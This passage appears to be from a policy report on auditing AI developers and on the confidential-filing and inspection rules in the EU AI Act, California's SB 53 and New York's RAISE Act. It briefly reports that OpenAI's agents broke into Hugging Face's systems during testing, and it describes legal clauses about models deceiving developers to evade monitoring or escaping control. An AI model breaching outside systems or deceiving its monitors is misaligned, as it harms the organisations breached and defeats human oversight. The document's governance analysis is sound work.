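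The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

Authorities that copy New York City's law should budget for people to check compliance. Its audit requirement created some demand for auditors, but gave the city no reliable way to find employers who skipped the audit or to tell a good audit from a bad one.

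### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. Auditors know this, so the hope of next year's contract can influence them even without a bribe or explicit threat. Brundage and colleagues expect the same pressure on AI auditors, who may also worry about losing access to the developer's next model. METR admits to this worry about access even though it takes no payment for independent assessments.

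#### An experiment with factory inspections

The best evidence on paid audits comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator.

In interviews before the experiment, auditors, factories and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, that was less than the cost of taking and analysing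 the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

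- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent agency, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the agency's.

In the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80%.

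Auditors who worked in both halves of the experiment reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. An accurate report posed the greatest risk to these plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

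The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A separate, weaker analysis suggested that tying pay to accuracy itself helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Some AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A second pollution inspector can test the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to deceive people, so two honest auditors might disagree about it. A repeat check would work well for simpler questions, such as how often a chatbot quotes the wrong fee, provided that the vendor keeps the tested version available.

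#### Evidence from finance

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict of interest because the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose. This fits what happened in Gujarat, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

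In response to accounting scandals, the US Congress created a private non-profit board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the stock market regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

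#### Remedies proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues want to apply much of this to AI. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, and large customers. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence, but in January they called for progress by the end of 2026. The White House timetable instead has each company hiring its own auditor by that date.

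Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, the factories lost control over both payment and selection. AI developers will resist random assignment because auditors would see their secrets, which is a fair concern. An authority could let a developer reject candidates on stated security grounds, then pick at random from the rest.

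Other proposals would limit conflicts of interest without changing who pays. Lead auditors could not own shares in the developer, and people who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. It is hard to stay below those thresholds in a tiny market. If the six companies in the accord were an auditor's only clients and paid equal fees, each would provide about 17%, so the auditor would need other customers or other kinds of work.

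Accreditation would give buyers a list of people and organisations with proven skills. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with extra ones for fields such as biosecurity. They expect accredited organisations to lead AAL-2 audits, but the accreditation programme was still a proposal when they recommended AAL-2 as a goal. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Strict entry requirements could make that shortage worse, but the qualification would be worthless if the requirements were lax. Buyers should treat accreditation as evidence of skill, not honesty, because Gujarat's auditors also had formal qualifications.

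**Oversight of auditors** is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat visits. The paper proposes a body modelled on the American accounting board, which would have other experts redo some audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would probably need new laws. Until then, the paper suggests that AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists pay for public reviews of audit quality. AI companies would then be helping to fund reviews of their own auditors, so the reviewers would also need money from other sources.

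**Liability** is harder to get right. Auditors who can be sued for careless work have a reason to be careful, but audit firms are small compared with developers, and one lawsuit could ruin them. They might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, or soften a report to avoid being sued by the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be responsible for harm within the scope of the audit.

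They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. IQWiG treated Pfizer's missing trials in much the same way.

A group of buyers can copy the core of the Gujarat system without any of these institutions. Suppose ten cities use the same permit chatbot. They choose the auditor together, and the vendor pays a fixed fee into an account that the cities control. The auditor marks 300 answers, and a permit officer who hasn't seen the marks checks a random 60 of them, which takes about five hours. If the auditor had passed 15 wrong answers as correct, the officer's sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. The cities should tell the auditor in advance that an officer will check some of the answers, but not which ones.

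## Confidential filings and regulators' powers to inspect

Authorities with legal powers can require evidence that a buyer has to negotiate for and that METR sees only by invitation. Three laws give authorities this power over developers of the most capable models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on documents that the developer writes, and only the EU law lets officials examine the model itself. A firm that only adds a city's documents and filters to someone else's model doesn't have to file anything under these laws.

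### What developers owe in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The developer must provide this on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, so the office may hold nothing on a model until it has a reason to ask.

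Companies that build on the model get a less detailed file, which must still give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. At a minimum, it must include the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, size and input limits, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results aren't part of that minimum, and the developer may also protect its trade secrets. A European integrator can therefore insist on knowing the model's intended tasks but may have to negotiate for its failure rate. The public gets a summary of the training data.

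The act places more duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can change this threshold and can designate other models because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. These developers must test their models, including by trying to break the safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

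#### The Code of Practice

Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

A signatory sends the AI Office its framework for managing severe risks and a report on each new model with systemic risk. The report covers the risks, the test results and the signatory's reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. The AI Office gets both documents without redactions, except those required by national security law. The signatory publishes only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information.

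Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than a comparable model already known to be acceptably safe or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers could often truthfully say they found none.

The code doesn't specify how much access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues suggest that questioning the model might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in abilities would justify grey-box access. White-box access might suit a release that depends on the evaluation's result. The AI Office could start from these suggestions when it judges whether a developer gave evaluators enough access.

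#### From documents to the model itself

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating in that order.

The European Commission's *Article 91* covers demands for documents. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

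*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through the developer's API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention model weights or hidden layers, but the wording seems broad enough to cover them. The GSA, by contrast, exempted its contractors from disclosing source code and weights.

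A developer that refuses access, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 78, officials and their experts must protect trade secrets and may ask only for what they strictly need. A developer therefore can't easily argue that showing them a document would destroy its value as a secret, but a European city buying an AI system can't read the documents they inspected.

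Article 92 provides for a "structured dialogue" about internal tests and safeguards before the office asks for access to a model, so starting gently, with letters to developers, is consistent with the law. Those letters don't show how the office would respond if a developer refused.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

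The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, is not covered.

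A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require the developer to use outside evaluators, so it may lawfully report that none took part, but a buyer can look this up without asking the vendor.

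The developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe and justify each redaction as far as possible without revealing the protected information. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't give any authority a specific right to see it.

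Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

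These filings are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor an annual incident report with anonymised and combined figures.

SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This provides some check on the confidential summaries, because an employee who has read the full assessment can report what a summary left out.

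#### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger the duty to report, because the law defines critical safety incidents so narrowly. It recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
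- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The breach apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the first three clauses don't apply. It is less clear whether the deception clause does. That clause has an exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and such a test is not necessarily designed to elicit deception. If the agents had also deceived OpenAI's monitors, the exception might not have applied. The developer decides such questions first, and has an obvious reason to choose the reading that requires no report.

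Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The suit may reveal internal records, but an incident report would have reached the state within 15 days.

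Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same breach was reportable under European law, but warns that future incidents may not be. The Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths and injuries, and sets a five-day deadline for the first report on them.

California could close much of the gap if it defined incidents by what the model did instead of how many people it hurt. A definition such as "the model entered another organisation's computers without permission" would have covered this breach. A buyer can put the same kind of definition in a contract, for example by requiring a report whenever the permit chatbot reveals a resident's personal data, whether or not the resident complains.

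### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit. They also had to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

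Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she agreed changes with the legislature. The changes align the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The new version omits the annual audit and the right to unredacted protocols.

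The governor's objection had some merit as an argument against the audit, since nobody had agreed on detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer. But officials don't need audit criteria to read an unredacted document, so her objection is a weak reason for dropping the right to see one.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text. Its definitions, published documents and redaction rule closely match California's, but it is stricter in several ways:

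- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so.
- A large developer can depart from the three-month schedule for confidential summaries only if the state agrees.
- A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
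- Large developers pay the costs of running the law between them.
- The state can consider further reporting or publication duties by regulation, such as information after an incident, without a new vote in the legislature.

New York copied California's definition of an incident, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach could go unreported there too.

DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, will receive the filings. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit, ASSET. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigators in her office.

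DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. From January, a buyer anywhere can check whether the developer behind a product is on it. A listing shows only that the developer has registered, not that DIGIT has approved its models.

### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority receives | Technical documentation on request; full risk frameworks and model reports from signatories; incident reports; access to the model if it asks | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same as California, plus statements of ownership and contacts |
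| What companies building on the model receive | Documentation on its uses, limits and training data | Only what is public | Only what is public |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data; summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary | Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks, transparency reports and a list of registered developers |
| Who decides on redactions | The developer, for the public summaries | The developer, with published reasons | The developer, with published reasons |
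| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for each further one |

### How the laws compare with the medicines record

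Drug trial disclosure failed where officials had no deadline, where nobody imposed the penalties, and where companies could black out text without a good reason. The AI laws fix some of these problems.

All three laws set deadlines for developers but are less strict about what officials must do with a filing. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't specify how quickly. New York's DIGIT has the same duty, also with no time limit. A developer could report an incident within its 72-hour deadline and then wait months for officials to ask about it.

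The American penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties for missing or misleading filings, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither state's law sets a fine for failing to do so. The existing fines may also go unused, as the FDA's have for missing trial results.

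California and New York let readers see an AI developer's reasons for redacting its framework and judge whether they make sense, whereas the European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps companies' reasons secret. But the EMA checks each reason before publication, while an AI developer publishes without prior review. The attorney general could argue in court that an unnecessary redaction made the document noncompliant, though a $1 million fine makes such a case unattractive. A state could combine the two approaches by having an official compare a sample of redacted passages with the full text, which the developer already has to keep.

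None of the three laws sets a point when secrecy ends, whereas Canada's rules do for most drug trial information. The California Legislature justified secrecy by saying that disclosing the filings could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". The second reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the fault, but the incident report stays exempt from public-records law. A better rule would release each incident report after a set period, such as a year, except for any passage the developer showed was still dangerous.

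People can ask the European Commission for documents under the same access regulation that researchers used to get drug trial reports. The Commission could refuse on commercial grounds. A request during an evaluation would probably fail, because the EU courts have let authorities keep whole files secret while a proceeding is open. A request after the evaluation might have a better chance, although the courts would have to decide whether the reasoning in the drug cases applies.

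### Arguments for and against filing in confidence

Developers may tell an authority more if the public can't read what they say. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provides some evidence for this, since the private version was more precise than the public one about how much AI had sped up the company's research.

However, Anthropic was dealing with an assessor it had invited, who couldn't fine it. A developer may be less frank with an office that can fine it. PTC made a similar argument about drug companies, and the EU courts rejected it. The argument is stronger for AI developers, particularly for risks that only the developer knows about, because they mostly need no approval to sell a product.

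Security is a better reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that information about a model's safety filters could help attackers get around them. An office that collects such information from every large developer also becomes a target for attackers, as METR has been. California restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to read them, which reduces the risk but leaves fewer people to notice a problem.

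The main argument against confidential filing is that it can inform an authority without helping anyone else. The FDA knew how many antidepressant trials had gone badly, while doctors read mostly about the successes. California's annual report on incidents could leave buyers similarly uninformed. Only a few companies are large enough to face most of SB 53's duties, so a city would learn almost nothing about its chatbot's developer from an anonymised total of, say, three incidents.

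Officials may also lack the staff to read what they receive. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* on 21 September that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire, a little over three months before the law takes effect. ASSET was still hiring in mid-November. This is a late start, but it's too early to call it a failure. Developers will pay DIGIT's costs, so finding specialists may be harder than finding money. In a November survey that StateScoop cites, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge for their states' AI work. The survey concerned governments' own use of AI, but regulators will compete for some of the same people.

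Even officials who have time to look can miss problems, as New York City's did when they checked employers under the hiring-tools law.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In drug regulation, the European Ombudsman doubted the reasons for several redactions that the EMA and AbbVie had agreed on. That doesn't prove that officials were serving AbbVie, but nobody would have known the reasons were weak if she hadn't been able to read the unredacted documents. The AI offices are too new to have a record. In New York, at least, developers can't threaten to withhold their fees, which are compulsory, and they don't choose the officials who read their filings.

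Confidential filing is easy to justify for working attacks and details of unreleased models, but much harder to justify for an authority's own conclusions. An AI authority could publish a one-page finding on each developer, as the FDA does with its rejection letters, stating what it read, whether the evidence supported the developer's public claims, and what it asked the developer to fix. These findings would be more useful to buyers than an anonymised annual total and wouldn't expose the underlying files.

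### Proposals that would change access to evidence

Neither American state requires outside testing. That may change in California. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent audits of AI models' safety, according to StateScoop. He also asked them to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. The effect of the audits will depend on whether auditors can see unredacted documents and whether developers must take part, since voluntary audits would mostly attract developers who expect to do well.

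*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's rewritten law supports this, since it copied both SB 53's strengths and its narrow definition of an incident.

Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers, as Goyal and colleagues note. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft when StateScoop described it in November, would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements. State lawmakers oppose the draft because it would override state AI laws. If it removed the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, the public could lose the frameworks and transparency reports, and the states could lose the incident reports. President Trump's December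 2025 order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A buyer who relies on a document that a developer publishes only because of state law should save a copy and require updates in the contract.

Another proposal, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), is for states to exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and exempts the copies DIGIT sends from New York's public-records law. SB 53 allows incident reports to go only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

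The RAISE Act doesn't define "governmental entity", so even a city that buys AI could ask DIGIT for a report about the developer of its chatbot. DIGIT might well refuse, particularly if the city could have to release the report under its own public-records law. Public buyers could make a more modest request, asking DIGIT to tell them when a reported incident affects a model they use and what to do about it.
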